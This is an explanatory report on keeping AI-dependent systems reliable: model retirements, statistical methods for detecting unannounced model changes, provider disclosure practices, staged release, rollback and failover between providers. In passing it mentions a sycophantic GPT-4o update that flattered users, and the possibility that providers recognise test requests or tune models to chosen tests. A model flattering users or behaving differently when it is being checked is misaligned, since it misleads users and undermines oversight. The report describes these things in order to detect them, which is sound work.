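Pinning, or fixing a system to one named version, doesn't protect against withdrawal, because the version works only while the provider keeps running it. Undated names can be retired too. OpenAI is retiring the name gpt-5 along with its dated version, and Anthropic is doing the same with claude-opus-4-5.

A provider can keep requests working by sending them to a different model. Google announced this automatic routing for some retiring Gemini models on 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Customers avoid an error, but the answers they receive may change. Private DevOps, a consultancy, says that relying on an alias similarly "trades a loud failure for a silent one". For the insurer, an error that stops claims for an hour may do less harm than weeks of slightly different decisions that nobody checks.

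If a model has downloadable weights, often called open weights, a company with its own copy can keep running the model after the developer retires it, or move it to another hosting company. A government could still prohibit the model's use, but it could not switch off every copy with a letter to one provider.

After the Fable 5 order, The New Stack suggested several such models as coding substitutes. Their developers had not built them in response to the order.

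| Model | Weights available by 18 June 2026? | What a customer needs or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's North Mini Code | Yes | Runs on one Nvidia H100, but performs well below the leading models |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code | Yes | About 595 gigabytes of weights, so it needs a server with several GPUs |
| Zhipu's GLM 5.2 | Promised for the following week | No published benchmarks at launch |

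An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the Kimi weights alone would fill more than seven. The insurer would also need people to run the servers, install security fixes and catch faults in serving software, such as the vLLM bug that made Gemma 3 miscalculate a food order. Renting the model from a hosting company avoids most of that work but makes the insurer depend on a shared supplier again, though this supplier is easier to replace because others can host the same weights.

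Weights that a company has already downloaded also cannot replace a hosted model that it cannot download. The New Stack concluded that the open models were good enough for work to continue but still trailed on the longest tasks. Future releases may have stricter terms. Tunguz writes in *The great segmentation* that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released one model under a permissive licence in August 2026 but required a review tied to $10 billion in revenue for hosting its flagship.

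### The work of moving to a successor

Changing the model name in a program can take a minute, and tools that accept several models make it easy, but checking whether the new model does the same job takes much longer. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch.

The successor may be better on average and still cause new problems. Suppose the insurer tests both models on 1,000 old claims, and the current model gets 940 right and the new one gets 960. The new model might have corrected 50 of the old errors and introduced 30 new ones. The insurer has to examine those 30, because they may all involve one kind of damage, or an instruction that the old model needed and the new one follows too literally. If the agent can approve payments or close claims, the insurer must also test which tools the new model calls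 and in what order.

Some old requests won't run. Developers could once set a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and many set it low to get consistent answers. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's new models have rejected any temperature but the default, and its October 2026 API version removed the option. Anthropic recommends written instructions instead, so an insurer that relied on temperature has to rewrite its prompts and check whether its records are still consistent.

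Fine-tuning (training a model further on a customer's own examples) makes moving to a new model more expensive. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with the models beneath them. An insurer with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose it on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI's self-serve platform will stop accepting new training jobs eight days earlier. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, which some customers used to test their models, to shut down on 30 November 2026, so they had to move their tests too. OpenAI will sometimes sell dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

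Greenberg Traurig adds that a substitute model may need a new review covering data handling, commitments to customers and industry regulations. An insurer can complete these checks in 60 days if it starts promptly. After an order like the one against Fable 5, it has to do them while claims pile up, unless it can switch to a model it has already tested.

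## How to detect a change the provider has not announced

After an unannounced update, a model still returns answers that look normal. Customers can check for a change only by examining those answers, which vary at random even when the model has not changed.

Statisticians handle such problems with a hypothesis test. They assume that the model behind the endpoint is the same as before (the null hypothesis). They then collect answers on two dates, measure how far the two sets differ (the test statistic), and calculate how often an unchanged model would differ by at least that much by chance (the p-value). If the p-value falls below a limit, usually 5%, they conclude that something has changed.

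Suppose the insurer sends the same photograph of a dented door 100 times in June and 100 times in July, and the agent records "moderate" damage 12 times in June and 19 times in July. A gap of seven or more would occur about one time in five even if the model had not changed, so this result is weak evidence of a change. Requiring a larger gap before raising an alarm would mean fewer false alarms but more missed changes, unless the insurer also collected more answers.

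### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study measured what customers would have experienced if the model name they used had switched from the March snapshot to the June one. OpenAI offered both snapshots openly, so the study did not uncover a silent update.

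An early version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Futurism's *Model Behavior* took this as support for users' complaints that ChatGPT was getting worse. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. When they tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime and the June version classified almost all of them as composite.

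Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test and found a smaller drop in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 99.7% of the numbers composite, so it was right about half the time. The March version still did much better than chance, which apparently contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any with a factor below 30, while about 95% of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range have one. The March version could recognise an even number as composite without a long calculation.

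A change in answer format explains another of the reported drops. The share of GPT-4's solutions to 50 programming problems that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June solutions passed. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and here the capability had improved. But they acknowledge that a customer's program that ran the code without removing the marks would have stopped working. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say whether the models are getting better or worse in general.

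Chen and colleagues also measured how much the model's answers varied by chance. Between March and June, GPT-3.5's answers changed on 27% of the questions in an opinion survey. When they ran the same version twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June. Without that baseline, they could not have told how much of the 27% was due to chance.

### Testing the style of thousands of texts

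In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) test a model's style rather than its accuracy. They ask the model for thousands of short fictional hotel reviews, news stories and tweets, using prompts such as "Please give me a fictional hotel review". Software then scores each text on features such as word count, vocabulary and how positive it sounds.

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one feature at a time. For word count, it calculates the share of texts in each sample at or below each length, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 43% of June's texts have at most 120 words, compared with 40% of July's, and no other length has a wider gap, the statistic is 0.03. With 11,000 texts in each sample, a gap of more than about 0.018 gives a p-value below 5%. Because the test compares the whole distribution, it can also detect a change that leaves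 the average length the same.

Testing more features makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent features and a 5% limit on false alarms for each, about 40% of comparisons would produce at least one false alarm. To correct for this, Dima and colleagues divide the limit by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction) or combine the p-values of several features into one (Fisher's method).

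The test easily distinguished five old OpenAI models from one another on most features. To simulate an update that arrives while the customer is still collecting texts, Dima and colleagues mixed the output of two models. With 11,000 texts per sample, comparing word counts detected the difference in 97% of sample pairs when 3% of the texts differed, but in none when 2% differed. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, too few for this test to detect.

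The test can detect a change to a system prompt, however. When Dima and colleagues told Llama 3 that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", but told it to ignore this, its book reviews looked normal to a reader. But the average sentiment score across 3,000 reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the test detected the difference.

The main drawback is the amount of text the test needs. A sample of 8,800 texts from the newest OpenAI model in the study contained 2.5 million tokens, which would cost about $30 at $12 per million. The test also cannot detect changes in content that leave style alone. If the insurer's model began to classify minor dents as moderate, its hotel reviews might not change.

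### Tracking the probabilities of one token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets much more information from each request. Some APIs can return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. The method sends a single letter, "x", and requests one token of output and these log probabilities.

The log probabilities vary even between identical requests, partly because providers process requests in batches and on different chips. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests before and after a possible change. The statistic is the mean, over all tokens, of the absolute difference between these two averages. For two tokens whose averages move from −0.5 to −0.6 and from −1.2 to −1.0, the statistic is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15.

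A permutation test then gives the p-value. With ten responses from each date, a program shuffles all twenty, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the statistic, repeating this many times. If the model is unchanged, the date makes no difference to the responses, so the real split should look like any random one. The p-value is the share of random splits with a statistic at least as large as the real split's.

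A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring, since hourly tests of an endpoint that never changed would produce about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule in the field. Each hour they compared two adjacent windows of 24 responses and reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A statistic of 1.0 means that token probabilities rose or fell by an average factor of about 2.7, so the rule does not report smaller changes.

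Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the providers.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
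| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models. Even allowing for that, changes were about four times as frequent at those companies as at OpenAI, xAI and Azure. Open weights let anyone check the original model, but not how a hosting company runs it.

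OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes. At the average rate for all providers, they would have had about six, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. This supports the company's assurance that it does not silently alter its API models, at least for large changes.

Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

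The method works only where an API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, 23% of reachable endpoints did. The method can miss changes that appear only later in an answer, such as a new limit on length. A provider could also recognise the test requests and treat them differently, or refuse them. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

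### Prompts with two equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that detects changes without log probabilities. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

A model gives every token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If only tokens A and B matter, and A's score is higher by d, the probability of A at temperature T is

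1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose the two are tied and a small update raises A's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, A's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and confirming this would take hundreds of thousands of requests. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few requests are enough. If A already had a clear lead, the model would output A every time at this temperature, both before and after the update, so the prompt would not help detect it.

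To find border inputs, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found one in fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints they tried. They then record 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference and later collect three new answers to each.

The simplest rule is to report a change if a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. This rule is unreliable with only three new answers, because an unchanged model that is evenly tied between two tokens gives the same token all three times on one prompt in four. B3IT therefore measures the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match, and averages it over the five prompts. Three identical answers to an evenly tied prompt give a distance of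 0.5, but an unchanged model would do this on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

In a field test, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this criterion. For one of them, the hosting company, Together AI, had noted in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

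B3IT found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. All the endpoints tested were cheap, averaging at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the result may not hold for the leading models. Models that reason before answering are harder to test because they may produce a long and expensive stretch of hidden reasoning before the first visible word. B3IT also needs a very low temperature, but Anthropic's newer models accept only the default.

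### Accuracy and cost

In both papers, Chauvin and colleagues tested their methods on models they had deliberately altered, for example by training them further or deleting some of their weights. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

| Method | Test | Accuracy (AUC) | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
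|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 2025, five models | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 2025, five models | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the wording of answers to 25 prompts | 2025, five models | 0.670 | $146 |
| B3IT | 2026, nine models | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Comparing the wording of answers at temperature 0 | 2026, nine models | 0.88 | $67 |

Log-probability tracking costs less than a thousandth as much as the algebra questions, though it is not clearly more accurate, since the margins of error overlap. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting the ten responses for one side of a test takes ten hours. Neither paper tested the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method of Dima and colleagues, which would cost about $1,600 a year to run weekly at $30 a sample.

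*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check and adds up the evidence from successive checks. In trials, it detected a new model or new serving software at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit that detects substituted models by asking fill-in-the-blank questions, counting the answers that differ from stored ones and calculating how likely that count would be by chance. The audit caught all ten downgrades in its tests.

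### Whether the change matters

An alarm from any of these methods means only that the answers have changed, and customers might not care about the change that caused it. In December 2025, the monitor that Leshin and colleagues built flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. At Chutes, one of the changes that log-probability tracking flagged was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

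Conversely, a serious fault can trigger no alarm. The bug that degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna would not have affected their answers to the letter "x". The insurer has to test its claims agent on claims to find out whether it has got worse, and that takes far more requests.

Suppose the agent passes 50% of a set of difficult test claims and the insurer wants to detect a fall to 47%. It chooses a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The number of trials for each version is approximately

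(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With 0.50 and 0.47, this is 7.84 × 0.4991 / 0.0009, or about 4,350. A standard correction for counting in whole numbers raises it to about 4,400 trials per version, or 8,800 in all. A drop of this size is realistic, since one line in Claude Code's system prompt lowered a test score by 3%.

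The number of trials needed depends mainly on the size of the drop. Detecting a ten-point fall from 50% takes about 400 trials per version, while detecting a one-point fall takes about 39,000. A higher starting rate also reduces the number. Detecting a fall from 94% to 91% takes about 1,200 trials per version.

The insurer needs many fewer trials if it gives both versions the same claims and counts how many results switch between pass and fail. If 10% of the results switch, about 870 claims are enough to detect a three-point drop in the pass rate. But the old version may no longer be available after a silent update, so the insurer must have saved that version's results beforehand.

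Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that tests for unannounced changes need calibration, as laboratory scales do. The tester should first compare two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then check that the test detects changes of known size. A tester who finds no change should also report how large a change the test could have missed. For example, with 1,000 trials per version and a pass rate near 50%, two identical scores are still compatible with a drop of about four percentage points.

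Kaplan's own experiments show that test settings also matter. He trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An insurer that tests its agent with reasoning on but runs it with reasoning off to save money could miss a serious change.

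### What providers disclose

Customers would need fewer of these tests if providers announced every relevant change. In August 2026, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) assessed how far nine companies that offer their own models do so. Its scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points, on matters such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety tests. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points, followed by Cohere (22), Anthropic (20), Google (18), xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek (15 each), AI21 (12) and Meta (8).

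| Practice | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Put dates or versions in model names | 9 |
| Publish a changelog | 8 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document a version that customers can pin | 5 |
| Describe changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both figures) |
| List which version each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| Flag changes that affect safety | 2 |
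| Name the exact version that underwent safety tests | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Let outsiders verify that the API runs the tested version | 0 |

Providers announce new models much more reliably than changes to existing ones. They publish many safety results that outsiders cannot tie to a particular version. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 refers to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers a version called gpt-5-2025-08-07. None of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot used.

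Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven companies that host other developers' models. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model, which can affect the answers. Replicate identified versions most precisely, giving each one a code calculated from its contents so a customer can check later that the version is identical.

Contracts may discourage outside checks. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses against building competing products that they could plausibly apply to benchmarking. These terms pose little risk to an insurer that checks its own claims agent, but they might put a researcher who publishes comparisons at risk.

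One author assigned the scores, though the other audited the evidence. The scores measure what companies publish rather than how carefully they manage changes internally, so a company could score badly and still rarely change a model.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure, each with its own duty:

- A large shift in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full new evaluation.
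- A measurable drift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component such as the system prompt, safety classifier or routing would require an entry in a log within a fixed time.

They also want legal protection for researchers who benchmark models in good faith. They do not specify exact thresholds, and they concede that providers might tune models to the chosen tests.

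The log might have helped most in the incidents of 2025 and 2026. In August 2025 Anthropic had not noticed its routing fault and so could not have announced it, but it could have logged the change in load balancing. Customers whose answers got worse on 29 August would then have had a date to compare with their own records. However, a log of every routing change would be very long, and most of the changes in it would be harmless.

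### Why providers do not announce every change

Providers sometimes misjudge how much a change matters. OpenAI said it had not proactively announced the sycophancy update because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also said that it lacked advanced research methods for tracking and communicating subtle improvements at scale. That is believable given the sample sizes above, since listing every three-point change across 100 kinds of task would take hundreds of thousands of trials for each release.

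Providers also have commercial reasons not to disclose changes. Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist fixed disclosure rules because the rules would raise costs, expose them to audits and limit their freedom to adjust a service quickly. Security can also be a legitimate reason, since a detailed description of a new safety filter could help people get around it.

These reasons justify leaving out details, but few justify giving no notice. A dated one-line notice that the serving software or a safety filter has changed requires no measurement, reveals little to an attacker, and would let customers know when to rerun their own tests.

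## Staged release, rollback, version pinning and failover

A dated notice helps customers look for a fault but does not stop it from reaching them. Suppliers can limit the damage by sending each update to a few systems first and reversing it if something goes wrong. Customers can stay on a fixed version, test new versions before adopting them, and keep a second provider ready.

### How large the first stage must be

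In a staged release, the supplier sends an update to a small share of systems first, and to more only if those keep working properly. CrowdStrike did not stage the release of its content file in July 2024.

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction q of the systems that receive an update, and the first stage is a random sample of n systems. Each system escapes the fault with probability 1 − q, and all n escape it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one system shows the fault is therefore

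1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the update crashes every machine, the first stage needs only one machine to reveal the fault. If it crashes one machine in 1,000, the first stage needs about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance of at least one crash.

| Share of systems that fail (q) | First stage needed for a 95% chance | Average failures in that stage | Failures if 1,000,000 systems update at once |
|---|---|---|---|
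| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3.0 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.0 | 1,000 |

Rarer faults need a larger first stage, but only about three systems in it fail on average.

The formula works only if the first systems to receive a change resemble the rest. OpenAI's monitoring service caused no trouble on a test cluster in December 2024 because only larger clusters failed. For that test q was zero, so testing on more clusters of the same size would not have revealed the fault.

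The supplier also has to notice the failure. If its monitoring detects a fault in an affected system with probability d, then q in the formula becomes qd. When nobody measures what went wrong, d is zero and no first stage is large enough to reveal the fault. For example, OpenAI tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group of users in April 2025, and they liked it, so their feedback did not reveal the flattery as a fault.

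### Waiting times and stopping rules

Some faults take time to appear, so the supplier has to wait between stages. Suppose it updates 1% of systems immediately, 10% after an hour and the rest after two hours. A fault that appears within minutes reaches 1% of systems, one that takes 90 minutes reaches 10%, and one that takes three hours reaches all of them. Claude Code's caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a release with ten-minute stages would have finished before anyone could see it.

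A person or program must also decide when to stop a release. An automatic rule is faster than a person, which matters when a release takes half an hour, but it has to distinguish a fault in the release from ordinary failures. Suppose the first stage has 3,000 machines, three of which crash in a typical hour for unrelated reasons, and the supplier halts the release if ten or more crash.

| Update | Expected crashes in the hour | Chance that the rule halts the release |
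|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3 | 0.1% |
| Crashes another 0.1% of machines | 6 | 8% |
| Crashes another 0.5% of machines | 18 | 98% |

With 3,000 machines, there is a 95% chance that the fault in the middle row crashes at least one, but the extra crashes are usually too few for the rule to distinguish from normal variation. If the supplier halts the release at six crashes instead, it catches this fault 55% of the time, but it also stops one healthy release in twelve. A larger first stage improves both figures.

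The rule should also count machines that have stopped reporting, because a crashed computer may be unable to report the crash. Requiring evidence of health before each new stage is safer than continuing until an alarm sounds, because the release then stops if the monitoring itself breaks.

### Urgent security updates

The main objection to staged release is that it delays urgent updates. While a security fix goes to 1% of computers, attackers can break into the other 99%. They can also compare the new software with the old to find the weakness that the fix closes.

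The harm from waiting depends on how fast the attack is moving. Suppose a supplier protects a million computers, and attackers break into one in 10,000 unprotected computers each hour. Updating 1% of the computers and waiting an hour before updating the rest leaves 990,000 exposed and allows 99 extra break-ins. Suppose also that one update in 1,000 crashes every computer that receives it. Releasing to everyone at once then causes an average of 1,000 crashes per update, and releasing to 1% first cuts that to ten.

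In this example, waiting an hour prevents 990 crashes but allows 99 extra break-ins. The wait is worthwhile unless a break-in does more than ten times as much harm as a crash, which it may if the attacker steals medical records. Cutting the wait to ten minutes reduces the extra break-ins to about 17 and still exposes a fault that crashes computers immediately. A break-in would then have to be 60 times as harmful as a crash to justify skipping the stage.

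Staging a fix does more harm than good when an attack is fast enough. If attackers break into 5% of unprotected computers an hour, even a ten-minute delay allows about 8,250 extra break-ins, and the supplier should probably release the fix to everyone at once. Such emergencies justify an exception that someone must invoke, but not sending every routine file to all customers at once.

### When rollback works

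Stopping a release protects the systems that have not updated yet. The others need a rollback, a return to the version that ran before, which is often the quickest repair because nobody has to understand the fault first. It depends on several conditions:

- The old version must still be available. For a hosted model, that means enough servers to run the old weights for everyone.
- The supplier must be able to deliver it, but some faults, including CrowdStrike's, block the usual means of repair.
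- The old version must be able to read whatever the new one has written. If an update changes how the insurer's agent stores claims, the previous software may not open the records made since.
- Engineers must know which change to reverse, which is hard when several partial faults overlap.
- The old version must be acceptable. Reversing a security update reopens the hole that it closed.

Rollback does not undo past actions either. If the insurer's agent has rejected valid claims for a week, someone still has to find and reopen them.

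### What pinning leaves exposed

Pinning a system to a dated snapshot lets the customer choose when to adopt a new model. The customer can test the new version for as long as the provider keeps the old one available.

Pinning a model version does not prevent faults in how the provider runs the model, as Anthropic's customers found in 2025. It also delays repairs, because if the provider corrects a weakness only in its next model, a pinned customer keeps the weakness until it upgrades.

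The provider eventually retires the snapshot, and many customers do not switch in time. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public GitHub code for changes that replaced retired models or interfaces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date, and the median delay was 39 days.

That figure overstates how many live products broke. Two people read a sample of the changes and classed 40% of the genuine replacements made after a shutdown as repairs to a working product. Another 45% looked planned and mentioned no failure. However, the data would not include programs that broke and were never repaired.

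Longer notice seems to help, but not in every case. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring models, and about 89% of replacements were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and only 13% were late, though customers may have planned ahead because they had to rewrite their code to leave it. A preview of GPT-4 with vision had six months' notice, and 97% of its replacements were still late. Experience didn't seem to help much. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of replacements were late the first time, and the rate was the same afterwards.

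In about 8% of the genuine replacements, the software hid the failure by catching the error and carrying on, for example by returning an empty result. One program that identified breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. An insurer's agent would hide the failure in a similar way if it treated a missing model as "minor damage".

In 94% of the changes, developers had to edit the program itself, because they had written the model's name into the code rather than a settings file.

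### Contracts, tests and gates

In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues proposed a procedure for deciding when to accept a new model. The customer first writes a production contract, a list of measurable requirements for the model's behaviour. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A compatibility gate compares the results in each group with the contract and holds the update for review if any group falls short.

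The paper's example is an assistant that writes code. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all of its structured output must have the right format, and none of its code may fail a security check. The insurer's contract might require that its payment system can read every claim record, that at least 94% of severity ratings are correct, and that every claim involving an injury goes to a human.

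Because each group has to pass separately, better letters cannot make up for missed injuries.

The proposal's own evidence is thin. In its small trial of seven Claude models, database and login code was mostly consistent, while output varied more on tasks that required a fixed format. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. But some of these comparisons are between large and small models rather than successive versions, so they are better evidence that models differ than that updates do harm. Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and did not test whether a gate would have protected a live product.

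*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides much stronger support for checking individual results as well as the average. Xu and Wu tested OpenAI models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions about science, mathematics and following instructions, asking each question 50 times. On tests where the newer model's average rose, by as much as 7.3 percentage points, it did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. Where its average fell, it did reliably better on up to 10.7%. The questions came from public tests, so the insurer would still have to find out which of its own claims the newer model handled worse.

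When the gate uses few tests, its results are unreliable because of chance. Suppose the contract requires more than 95% of answers to pass and the insurer runs 100 tests. A model whose true pass rate is 96% would fail the gate 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 93% would pass it 16% of the time. If the contract allows no failures, the staged-release formula applies again. If 300 tests all pass, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

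Tests can block an update only if the customer can stay on the old version. After a silent change to the serving software, there may be no old version to return to. The same tests can then only detect the problem, and the insurer has to rewrite its prompts, use another model or send claims to people. Few developers seem to test this way, as only 4.5% of the changes in Kim's data mentioned an evaluation or regression suite.

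### Failover between providers

Failover means switching automatically to a substitute when the usual supplier fails. Customers often do it through a gateway, a program that sits between their software and several providers. LiteLLM and OpenRouter are two examples.

The gateway first has to detect the failure. An error code is clear, but a slow answer might still arrive, so the customer chooses how long to wait. The gateway shouldn't switch after one failed request, because a retry will often work. A rule that switches after three failures in a row responds almost at once to a total outage, but takes an average of 84 requests to trigger when 25% of requests fail at random, as at the peak of OpenAI's June 2025 outage. Rules that count failures also can't detect when requests succeed but the answers get worse.

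The gateway then sends the request to another provider. The insurer must already have an account with that provider and permission to process customers' data there. Providers expect different formats, so the gateway may have to move the system prompt to another part of the request and relabel the messages.

The customer should choose a substitute model before it needs one. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, describes a method for banks that combines 452 public tests into scores for different kinds of work. An average model scores 50, and ten points equal one standard deviation. The bank picks the best model from a different provider and uses the gap in score to estimate how much performance it would lose by switching. Hudson presents the scores as a way to make a shortlist, which the bank must then test on its own work.

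The backup model may not respond to the same instructions in the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised system prompts for one model and tried them on others, testing whether the models could tell if one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) had better results on chess puzzles, where transferred prompts raised accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two. Because a prompt's performance on one model doesn't reliably predict its performance on another, the insurer needs to test the backup with its own prompt and with the tools that read policies and approve payments.

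### Conversations and other lost state

A substitute also needs to know what has happened so far. Pandey and Singh (2026) tested this in *ContinuityBench* with 150 invented conversations. In each one, the user gave a fact in the first message, such as a favourite cuisine, and asked about it in the last. The researchers simulated a failure of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at that point and switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over five runs, Claude recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases when it received the whole conversation, and in none when it received only the last message.

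The second result was inevitable because Claude was never sent the fact. Pandey and Singh, who work for the gateway company Metriqual, call this the standard way to switch. But they also say that LiteLLM forwards the identical request, and a request in OpenAI's usual chat format already contains the whole conversation, so an ordinary gateway would often pass the test.

The danger is greater when the provider keeps the history. An agent built on a service such as OpenAI's Agents API may store its conversation, uploaded files and intermediate results on OpenAI's machines, where the insurer can't reach them during an outage. The insurer needs its own copy to switch providers in the middle of a claim.

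Keeping a copy of the conversation history also creates risks. When Pandey and Singh ran 100 conversations at once, a bug in their test software mixed the histories together, and the share of correct answers fell to about 28%. The same mistake at an insurer could send one policyholder's medical details to the agent handling another's claim.

### Capacity when everyone switches

The number of customers who can switch at once depends on which provider fails. Suppose three providers handle 50, 30 and 20 million requests an hour, and each has room for 20% more. If the largest fails, the other two can take only 10 million of its 50 million requests. If the smallest fails, the others can take 16 million of its 20 million.

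Customers already run into rate limits, which cap how much they may use, on ordinary days. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on records from more than 1,000 of the monitoring company's customers, found that 5% of model calls failed in February 2026. Rate limits caused 60% of those failures, or about 3% of all calls. In March they affected roughly 0.6% of calls. An insurer that normally sends its backup only a few test requests may have a limit there far below its full workload.

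Pandey and Singh sent 100 conversations to a free Google Gemini account that allowed 15 requests a minute, with every rejected request retried exactly two seconds later. The account never recovered, and the flood of connections eventually crashed the gateway. Making retries wait for random, increasingly long intervals stops that kind of surge but does not add capacity.

The insurer can pay to reserve capacity, or send 10% of its claims to the backup every day, which keeps the account active and shows whether the prompts still work. It can also rank claims in advance so that injury claims get the available capacity before claims for scratched doors. These measures protect individual customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that present failover arrangements mainly manage load for single organisations, and proposes shared protocols to spread demand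 across providers. Even those would fail if the remaining providers had too little spare capacity or if several had trouble at once, as on 3 September 2026.

### How common are hot backups?

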